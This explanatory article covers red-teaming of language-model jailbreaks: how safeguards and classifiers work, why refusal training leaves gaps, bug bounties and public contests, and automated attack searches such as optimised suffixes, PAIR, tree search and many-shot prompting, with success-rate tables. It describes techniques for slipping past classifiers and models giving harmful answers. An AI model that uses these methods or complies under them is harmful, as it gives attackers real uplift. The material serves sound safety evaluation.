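# Red-teaming reports of jailbreaks in aligned language models: how they are produced and what they show about remaining risk

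## What a red-team report of a jailbreak contains

In red-teaming, testers backed by a language model's developer or an outside evaluator try to make the model break the developer's rules. Many of those rules require the model to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that gets the model to help anyway. Red-team reports record what the testers tried, on which system, and how often it worked. Developers publish them when they release a model, and government institutes, companies and academic groups publish their own.

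### The aligned model and its safeguards

In pretraining, a developer trains a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The model learns languages, facts, programming and writing styles, along with much that the developer would not want to give every user. The developer then trains it further, on far less data, to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. The result is an aligned model, meaning one trained to follow its developer's rules, including rules about what to refuse.

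Developers no longer rely on refusals alone. They use several layers of protection against misuse, together called "safeguards". *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes safeguards as technical interventions that stop users from eliciting harmful information or actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of three models, describes such layers in some detail. In addition to refusal training, OpenAI uses classifiers, which are separate models that read inputs, outputs or the main model's internal activations and block what looks harmful. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower "safety reasoner", which decides whether to block the answer. In the two larger models, another classifier monitors the activations while the model writes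 and can pause a reply partway through. OpenAI also reviews accounts, which can end in a ban, and gives vetted security researchers and life-science organisations help that other users do not get. The classifiers still miss some cases; on a deliberately hard test set, the combined system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

Some jailbreaks work for a single question, while a universal jailbreak works on most prohibited requests in a domain without being redesigned for each one. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that seriously harmful projects take many exchanges with a model, so an attacker needs a method that keeps working. This is why testers worry most about universal jailbreaks. Prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page,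 to hijack the task the model is doing for its user.

In the 1960s, the US military had red teams represent the Soviet Union against blue teams representing the United States, and computer security specialists later borrowed the idea to examine their own systems as an attacker would (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). Two studies in 2022 applied red-teaming to language models on a large scale. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to write half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot and a classifier to identify offensive replies; 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply. Further training of the question-writing model raised that share above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the word "invisible", so the testers had mostly found the same weakness repeatedly. For *Red Teaming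 Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paid 324 crowdworkers to talk models into bad behaviour and collected 38,961 attacks. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types tested showed no such trend. Both approaches are still in use, with much larger budgets and more serious subjects. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated search for universal jailbreaks, and four private red-teaming organisations tested its safeguards for more than a month.

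### Why refusal training leaves gaps

The most widely used explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two causes.

One explanation for why jailbreaks work is called competing objectives. Training pushes a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay within its safety rules, and these goals usually agree. A jailbreaker writes a request that makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or breaking off a text in an unlikely place. For example, a bookshop's assistant might be told never to give away the ending of a detective novel. It politely refuses when a customer asks for the murderer's name. But when another customer asks for a complete summary of every chapter for a reading group, it includes the name, because its training to be thorough outweighs the rule.

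Mismatched generalization is the other cause. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can understand kinds of requests that it never learned to refuse. Suppose the bookshop's developer wrote all the training examples for the no-spoilers rule in English, but the model also reads Welsh. A customer who asks for a spoiler in Welsh may get it because the model didn't learn to apply the rule in that language.

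To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues built attacks from them and then removed the part they thought made each one work. One attack based on competing objectives drew harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 on 22% of 32 requests. When they replaced its key phrase with a neutral greeting, the rate fell to 6%. The evidence on mismatched generalization came partly from comparing models. When the researchers disguised requests in a standard computer encoding, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, whereas GPT-4 understood them and gave harmful answers to 34%, so its added capability made it more vulnerable to this attack. Patching one type of attack did not help much. Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play, resisted nearly all the role-play attacks, but at least one other technique worked for each of the 32 requests.

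They argued from this that larger models and more data would not solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simple filter cannot flag a message it cannot read.

Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, and they describe their confirmation of the diagnosis as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for particular failures were insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returns to mismatched generalization by combining techniques that a model can resist one at a time. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 are long out of date, but OpenAI now uses a reasoning model to check another model's answers, which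 is close to what Wei and colleagues recommended.

### The fields of a report

No standard exists for what a red-team report must disclose. Feffer and colleagues looked at six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found that only half had resulted in published, specific examples of harmful behaviour. They drew up a list of questions that testers should answer before, during and after an exercise. For jailbreaks, a reader needs the eight fields shown in the table, which covers two tests three years apart.

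| Field | Wei and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI, automated test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A chat user who can reword a request but not change the system's settings | An attacker who wants one technique for many cybersecurity tasks |
| Access | Black-box | The developer's own |
| Target | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude v1.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, with blocking off and with safeguards on |
| Harmful requests | 32 based on the developers' red-teaming, then 317 new ones | Tasks from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark |
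| Effort | 30 techniques | Over 700,000 GPU hours of search |
| Judge | The researchers, by hand | Completion of the task |
| Result | GPT-4, 32 requests: 94% for the best technique, 100% if any technique counts | Best attack found: 83.0% with blocking off, 10.0% with safeguards on |
| Fix and retest | Notice to both developers before publication | 0% for the same attack after further fixes |

The threat model describes the goal, skill, budget and access of the attacker the testers have in mind. With black-box access, testers see only the model's replies. With white-box access, they have its weights (the numbers set during training), and with grey-box access, they see some internals of the safeguards. OpenAI reports that the AI Security Institute had grey-box access to GPT-5.6, including the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the exact wording of the policy it applied. Ordinary attackers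 have neither, so the institute's testers could find weaknesses faster than an outsider would. Once someone has found a jailbreak, using it may take no special access.

The target matters because testers often attack the bare model, without classifiers, to measure its refusals alone. In OpenAI's automated test, switching the safeguards on cut the jailbroken model's task completion from 83.0% to 10.0%. With no jailbreak and no blocking, the model completes 83.6% of the same tasks, so the attack barely reduced its skill, though some other jailbreaks reduce it more.

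Sets of harmful requests vary greatly in size. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, used 7,826 requests in ten categories of harm. A larger set gives a steadier percentage, but the percentage is harder to interpret if the set mixes minor requests with serious ones.

Effort can mean hours, computing power, money or number of attempts. It also matters whether the attack was static (fixed in advance) or adaptive (revised based on the target's responses). *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. The estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The testers found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

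The reported success rate for the same model can vary widely with how many techniques a tester tries on each request. In an invented example, a tester has 100 harmful requests and ten jailbreak techniques. She tries one technique once on each request, gets harmful answers to 12, and reports a success rate of 12%. A colleague with the same model, requests and judge tries all ten techniques on every request and counts a request as broken if any of them works. He reports 41%.

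Both testers are reporting an attack success rate. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of the field, give the usual formula:

ASR = (1/|D|) × Σ I(Qᵢ)

Here D is the set of adversarial queries, |D| is their number, and I(Qᵢ) is 1 if the model complied with query Qᵢ and 0 if it did not. The result therefore depends on who or what judges compliance, which may be a person, another model or a crude search for words of apology. Ganguli and colleagues had the attackers rate their own success on a scale from 0 to 4. Scoring remains in dispute. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) argues that its own yes-or-no rate of 22.6% understates the weakness of three models because it ignores partial leaks.

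The report ends with the fix and the retest. Feffer and colleagues often found it hard to tell from the public record whether a developer had fixed the problem. Even if the old attack fails in the retest, a slightly altered version might still work.

### What a report can claim

A report with these fields filled in may support three kinds of claim, each of which needs different evidence: that a jailbreak exists, that an attack succeeds at a certain rate, or that harm of a certain size could follow.

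A single reproducible jailbreak proves that the model can be jailbroken, however low the average success rate is. A developer may find that only 0.1% of thousands of attempted attacks succeed, but one of those successes could still be a universal jailbreak.

A claim about how often a jailbreak works applies only to the requests, attacks and target model tested. Perez and colleagues wrote that if none of their generated questions drew a harmful reply, that would be evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases they had tested. The strength of such evidence depends partly on statistics and partly on whether real attacks resemble the test cases, which the test cannot establish.

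Harm is the hardest to establish, since most of the relevant facts lie outside the model. It depends partly on whether the answer was correct. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success without scoring its accuracy, which suited a study of refusals. Harm also depends on uplift, the help a model adds beyond what the attacker could get from a search engine or a freely available model. A jailbreak that yields a page of common knowledge provides almost no uplift. The attacker must also be able to act on the answer before being caught in an account review.

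According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, in AI Frontiers, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged narrow cybersecurity jailbreak. Judging whether the shutdown was proportionate requires knowing what the jailbreak would have let someone do, not just that it existed. When the model returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

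Residual risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm that remains possible after the developer has added safeguards and fixed the known jailbreaks. No test measures it directly. It can persist even after successful repairs. In every round of testing GPT-5.6 up to its launch, the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, often within hours, and OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific ones it received. The institute still expects further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI thinks any model will likely have some universal jailbreaks, and it builds its safeguards so that finding one takes considerable time and effort.

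## Expert testers, contests and bounties

Human red-teaming ranges from crowdworkers who chat with a model for half an hour to specialists who spend weeks on one company's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes in detail an engagement between these extremes. Anthropic had built classifiers to stop people from using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It wrote a list of permitted and prohibited content, which it called a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier checked each user's input, while another checked the reply as the model wrote it and could cut it off partway. For two months, Anthropic offered outsiders money to get past both.

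### From recruitment to retest

Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, choosing them for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. It estimates that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Ganguli and colleagues were less selective in 2022. They found 307 of their 324 testers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations.

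The developer also has to decide what the testers should look for. Anthropic set ten questions about weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that got answers to all of them. Ganguli and colleagues let testers choose their own topics, which turned up a wide range of harms but left gaps. For example, they saw no attempts to obtain malicious code, although the models had learned some programming.

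Anthropic's testers could query the guarded model and knew how the classifiers fitted together, but they couldn't access the model's weights. Testers work mostly through conversation, sending a message, reading the refusal or partial answer, and adjusting the next message. Ganguli and colleagues showed their testers two replies at every turn and asked them to pick the more harmful one. This doubled the chance of catching a harmful reply, and the choices became training data for a model that scored harmlessness.

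Testers need to keep records as they go, because a jailbreak that nobody can reconstruct is hard to fix. Ganguli and colleagues had each tester write down a plan before the conversation. In later bounties, Anthropic required participants to document how they developed an attack and how long it took.

To judge the reports, Anthropic collected answers to the ten questions from a model without safety training, then turned their main points into a scoring rubric. A language model graded each submission against the rubric, and an answer passed if it scored at least half the average of the model without safety training. For most of the programme, testers learned which of their answers had passed and could then try once more, with feedback that a real attacker without scientific training would not get.

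A developer has to find out why a jailbreak worked before fixing it. One report in the bounty appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. The classifier had correctly flagged the reply, so retraining it would not have helped. Anthropic has since made such work routine, and describes a bounty programme for universal jailbreaks, contractors who watch public forums and black markets for new ones, and a set of rapid responses. After a fix, testers should try the old attack and its variations on the version customers will use.

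### The kinds of attack people find

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sorted attacks by how they work. They gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome a two-hour session each with Minerva-7B, a small model for Italian and English. The nine tasks included getting the model to make biased statements, give harmful information and reveal a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with an average of 2.95 adversarial messages each. The researchers labelled every conversation with techniques from seven families: impersonation and fiction, false claims of privilege, persuasion, cognitive overload, disguise, conflicting goals and data poisoning. A conversation could have several labels, since attackers often combine techniques.

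Role-play and false context exploit the model's reliance on what the user says about the situation. A user may present a request as part of a story or a research project, or claim to be an administrator, and the model usually cannot check. These attacks also exploit competing objectives, because staying in character is a way of following instructions. Ganguli and colleagues found successful role-play attacks on their RLHF model in their own informal tests, but the collection of attacks they published contained none of this type.

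Other attackers start with harmless questions and move towards the prohibited one in steps that each look like a small extension of the last. This exploits a weakness in many defences, which judge messages one at a time even though the harmful intent is spread over the conversation. Giarrusso and colleagues point out that a detector trained to recognise harmful content has little to detect until late in such an exchange.

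Disguised and translated requests exploit mismatched generalization, the gap between the requests a model can interpret and those it has been trained to refuse. If classifiers guard the system, the disguise has to get past them too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get the model to write its reply in terms that made sense only alongside the request, so a classifier given only the reply could not interpret it.

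An attacker can also split a task into innocent-looking parts and have the model combine them. This works against any check that examines the parts separately. Cunningham and colleagues saw attackers scatter a request through a longer harmless text to get it past the input classifier.

Disguising or splitting a request often makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, using two attacks that combined these methods. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. The difference worried the researchers, who thought attackers could probably find versions that reduced the model's ability less.

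### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

In the 2025 bounty, Sharma and colleagues received 113 reports. None answered all ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six. At full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best tester reached six by combining several reports. The researchers estimate from usage logs and surveys that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that this may be too high because it relies partly on testers' own accounts of their hours.

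The classifiers seem to have provided most of the protection. The researchers replayed a random tenth of the testers' queries against different versions of the system. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and about 14% of the time on one with ordinary refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The rate was only 16% even on the unprotected model because many testers had reworded the questions so heavily that they no longer asked for much that was harmful. The highest-scoring reports often relied on such rewording, or on very long answers that picked up rubric points through volume, so they exposed weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers.

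The prototype was also easier to defend than a commercial system because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, a rate too high for a product with paying customers.

The programmer Simon Willison objected on his weblog to the goal of finding a universal jailbreak, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues had focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable, detailed help with many steps. In a simplified model, they gave an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. At that rate, someone who needed answers on ten independent steps would have about a 0.6% chance of getting them all. But the steps may not be equally hard. Only four reports in the bounty contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer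 to the easiest. A trained chemist stuck on one step may need only a partial jailbreak, so Willison's objection is strongest for attackers who already know a good deal.

Anthropic then opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants did so in the last two, using ciphers, role-play, substituted words and prompt injection. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

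So the public broke the system in roughly the time that the bounty hunters had spent without success. Anthropic gives two reasons why the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live product it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the defences. A cash prize announced on the third day may have increased effort towards the end.

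The 2026 successor uses an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the reply together with the request, which makes disguised replies harder to slip through. To save computing power, the final system first runs a linear probe, a very lightweight classifier that works on the main model's internal activations. It sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, which needs more computing power. In a month of testing on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

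Cunningham and colleagues ran bounties on four versions, with top payments of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
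| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but the numbers in the third column are very small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. At the exchange classifier's rate, the same number of attempts would produce about two, so there is even less evidence that the final system is stronger than the exchange classifier. The bounties also differed. Between the second and third, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the rewards for universal attacks, and the classifiers protected three different Claude models over the series.

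The zeros in the last column depend on counting an attack as universal only if it got the model to answer all eight questions. Elsewhere in the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The one vulnerability in the final system could count as universal by that definition, since it yielded answers to at least six of the eight.

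### Public contests

Companies also test models in open competitions, where anyone can enter and the same participants attack many models. Gray Swan, a security company, runs several on a website called the Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest on AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and take actions. Participants won money for making agents produce malicious code, misinformation or violent content, or for using images to get past the agents' rules. Gray Swan adds successful attacks to its benchmarks and leaderboards, so they can be used to test later models.

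Contests bring in many more people than a company could hire, but the organisers have less control over what participants do. If participants could choose their targets by name, they might all attack a famous model or one known to be weak, and the success rates would partly reflect that choice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later Arena contest that covered 13 models and 37 types of harmful behaviour. To deal with selective targeting, the organisers gave each model a random alias that differed between participants. They also counted exploratory chats separately from submissions, because someone who experimented for 50 chats and submitted one success would otherwise appear to have a perfect record.

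That contest tested prompt injection, so its results do not show how easily a user could get a prohibited answer. Gray Swan has repeated the format several times in 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls a new three-week bounty the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, but the report comes from the developer Reflection, which is one of the bounty's sponsors.

### Hours to a jailbreak

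The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak for requests related to biological misuse in two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The first took an expert 10 minutes, and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Once found, the attacks worked about equally well. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so the improvement is in how much work an attacker has to do.

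Progress has been uneven. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* said his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and about five hours to jailbreak others. Developers have concentrated their defences on biological misuse, and the institute found models much easier to jailbreak in other areas. It also found that open-weight models had little resistance to jailbreaks. More capable models were not reliably safer. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with how well they withstood attacks from the Gray Swan agent contest, capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes most of the differences to how much effort a company puts into its safeguards.

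In spring 2026, the institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against cyber misuse. Its experts found a universal jailbreak after six hours of work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including requests in which the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. The test therefore doesn't show whether the updates worked, and the six-hour figure applies only to the earlier version. The institute later broke the safeguards on GPT-5.6 as well.

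The times of seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 are not directly comparable, because one test concerned biology and the other cybersecurity. Defenders have a harder job in cybersecurity because so many legitimate users ask questions similar to those of attackers. Even within one domain, the time depends on several things besides the strength of the safeguards.

The time an attack takes depends partly on the tester's skill, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts did. It also depends on earlier practice. A tester who has spent months breaking similar systems starts with ideas that a newcomer would need many hours to develop, and the recorded time doesn't include those months. In the institute's comparison, the 10-minute attack used a vulnerability that was already public, while the seven-hour attack required a new one. If someone published the second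 attack, the next person might need only minutes to use it, at least until the developer responded.

Access can also shorten the search. The institute had grey-box access to GPT-5.6, for example, so its search times on that model are a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need.

Estimates of the time needed to break a system can differ by a factor of 50 or more depending on whose hours are counted. In the bounty on Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the one successful tester reported spending 30 hours on the attack, while all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. An average over successful attacks leaves out everyone who gave up, so it can make a system look easier to break than it was for most people who tried. A stricter standard for success, such as eight questions out of eight instead of six, also makes the time longer.

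The hours experts need to find a jailbreak are most informative when the same team tests successive versions of a model with the same access, requests and standard of success. Even then, the team gets better with practice, so the time it needs could stay the same although the safeguards have improved.

### Where human testers help and where they fall short

People are good at finding weaknesses that nobody thought to test for. Participants in Anthropic's bounty were asked to attack the classifiers, but they found the 128-token error, and some exploited the grading rubric. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that human red-teaming must accompany automated tests, because a developer who relies on a fixed set of synthetic attacks may build defences that work only against that set. A person can also pursue a realistic goal over a long conversation, noticing when an answer is vague or wrong and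 asking for the missing part.

Results from human testers depend heavily on a few individuals. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected, and some were much more effective than others. The researchers checked and concluded that this had not distorted their main findings. A team of ten or twenty experts, however, might report a universal jailbreak only because it included one gifted tester.

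Payment affects what testers do. Some of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers, who were paid per task, reused one template with different words filled in, producing many attacks with little variety. Anthropic's bounty hunters could claim their reward once an answer was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

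People also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the attacks on the same five-point scale that the attackers had used. Agreement among the three reviewers and the attacker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. Judging some answers required knowledge of chemistry or weapons that the raters may not have had.

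Human tests are difficult to repeat because testers remember what worked and developers change the system in response. Repeating the Rome students' test on another model would involve either different students or the same ones with more experience. Small changes in who takes part and what tools they have can also overturn a reassuring result. Participants in the bounty on Anthropic's two-stage system found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

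## Automated search for jailbreaking prompts

An automated search for jailbreaks hands the human tester's trial and error to software. A program proposes a prompt, sends it to the target model, scores the reply and revises the prompt, and it repeats the cycle until it finds a jailbreak or uses up its budget. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, state the goal formally as finding a prompt P for which

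J(P, R) = 1

where R is the target's reply to P, and J is a judge that returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, see the same loop behind most adaptive attacks, including those that people carry out by hand. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the next prompt, and that choice determines what access a tester needs and how much the search costs.

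### Four ways to search

Testers who have a model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a particular reply more likely. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used such calculations to find suffixes, short strings of tokens that go at the end of a harmful request. Their program tried to minimise the loss

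L(x) = −log p(y | x)

where x is the request with its suffix and y is the opening of an answer that complies. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to begin that way, and a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. A program can't change a word very slightly, as it could lighten a pixel in an image. It therefore uses the gradient, or slope, of the loss to shortlist tokens worth swapping, tries some of the swaps and keeps the best.

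In 2023, Zou and colleagues used optimised suffixes to get harmful behaviour from Vicuna, a small open model, on 99 of 100 requests. Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on closed ones, with success rates reaching 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. The researchers suspected that the attack transferred well to the GPT models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Most such suffixes are nonsense text, so a filter for improbable text can catch them. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2023 paper, still considered gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommended searching through ordinary text.

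A second language model can search for jailbreaking prompts. In Chao and colleagues' PAIR method, an attacker model writes a prompt, a judge scores the target's reply, and the attacker reads the reply and score before trying again. PAIR jailbroke GPT-4 on 48% of 100 requests and Gemini Pro on 73%, averaging about 24 queries per success. Against Vicuna, a success took ten queries and cost less than three cents. PAIR did badly against models with a reputation for strong safety training, succeeding on 4% of requests for Llama 2, 3% for an early Claude model and none for Claude 2.

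*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's separate lines of revision into a branching tree. At each step, the attacker model writes several variations, and an evaluator model prunes the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The highest-scoring variations become the starting points for the next step. Against GPT-4, the method succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. With only one variation per step, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without this pruning, success stayed within 12% of the full method, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries.

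Many-shot jailbreaking needs less searching, because the attacker can simply make the prompt longer. It exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real question at the end. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. The trend followed a power law:

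−E[log P(harmful response | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is an average over many questions, and it falls as the harmful response becomes more likely. C reflects how strongly the model resists at the start, α determines how quickly further examples reduce that resistance, and K is the level at which the curve flattens. If C is 4, α is 0.5 and K is zero, the typical probability of the harmful response with one example is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. It rises to 14% with four examples, 37% with 16 and 61% with 64.

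Larger models learned faster from the examples, so they needed fewer. Ordinary safety training made a harmful answer to a bare question less likely but did not reduce α, so a long enough prompt still worked. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper, reports more success from classifying and modifying prompts before they reach the model. One such technique cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. The models in all these results are now several generations old.

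Testers can also train the attacker model by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes prompts, each prompt earns a reward based on the target's reply, and training adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely. DeepMind trained its 2022 question-writing model this way, and the model came to rely on the word "invisible". Such repetition is a common problem because an attacker that has found one weakness earns no extra reward for finding another unless the reward also covers novelty. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) therefore aims for variety among successful attacks as well as a high number of them. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an AI agent instead edits the code of an attack strategy, runs an experiment with a fixed budget, and keeps or reverses the edit depending on success, variety, novelty and coverage.

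| Search | Access to the target | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | White-box, or the weights of another model from which attacks transfer | About 256,000 queries per request in Chao and colleagues' comparison |
| Attacker model | Black-box | A second model, and often fewer than 30 queries per success on the models of 2023 and 2024 |
| Many-shot | Black-box, through an interface that accepts long invented dialogues | Hundreds of examples, with prompts of up to about 70,000 tokens |
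| Reinforcement learning | Black-box | Training the attacker, for which Nasr and colleagues give no price |

### Three Claude models under automated attack

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* shows how well PAIR and tree search still work after developers have had years to train their models against them. Nicola Franco ran the study at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, where he heads the AI Security Lab, using the lab's own red-teaming toolkit. Anthropic had no part in it. The first edition, from June 2026, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. Franco had black-box access to all three. An open-weight model without refusals wrote the attack prompts, so no human expert had to.

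The 7,826 harmful requests fall into ten categories and 55 subcategories. They range from child exploitation and ransomware to financial advice and trademark misuse, so the overall rates combine very different harms.

Franco used four families of attack: PAIR, tree search, persuasion and fixed transformations. Persuasion rewrites a request once, for example by appealing to authority, without using the target's reply. The fixed transformations include encodings, stock role-play and splitting a request into pieces. Franco applied six of them to every request, making 46,956 attempts on each of the two original models.

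A fast scorer guided the searches, and a panel of other models then judged every reply it had flagged. In the first edition, two of the three judges had to agree that a reply was harmful. One judge confirmed 99% to 100% of the replies it reviewed, so in practice a vote from one of the other two was enough. The revision used a new panel of five judges and required four to agree. The table gives the share of attempts that each panel confirmed as jailbreaks.

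| Attack family | Opus 4.8, first panel | Opus 4.8, new panel | Fable 5, first panel | Fable 5, new panel | Fable 5.1, new panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 11.5% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | 8.0% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 4.7% | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.7% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed transformations | 0.18% | 0.17% | 0.04% | 0.04% | Not run |

The PAIR figures are less comparable than the others because PAIR covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5. The new panel confirmed 1,315 jailbreaks for Opus 4.8, 620 for Fable 5 and 1,282 for Fable 5.1, which was tested against only two of the four families.

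Fixed transformations have almost stopped working on their own, but people can still use the same ideas. Some winners of Anthropic's 2025 public challenge used ciphers and role-play, which they could adjust after each failure. The fixed set included a short version of many-shot jailbreaking, with a few examples instead of hundreds, so its failure is weak evidence about very long prompts.

The averages conceal large differences between categories. These are the rates for tree search under the new panel:

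| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Crime and economic harm | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Sexual, violent or culturally offensive content | 8.8% | 5.6% | 10.8% |
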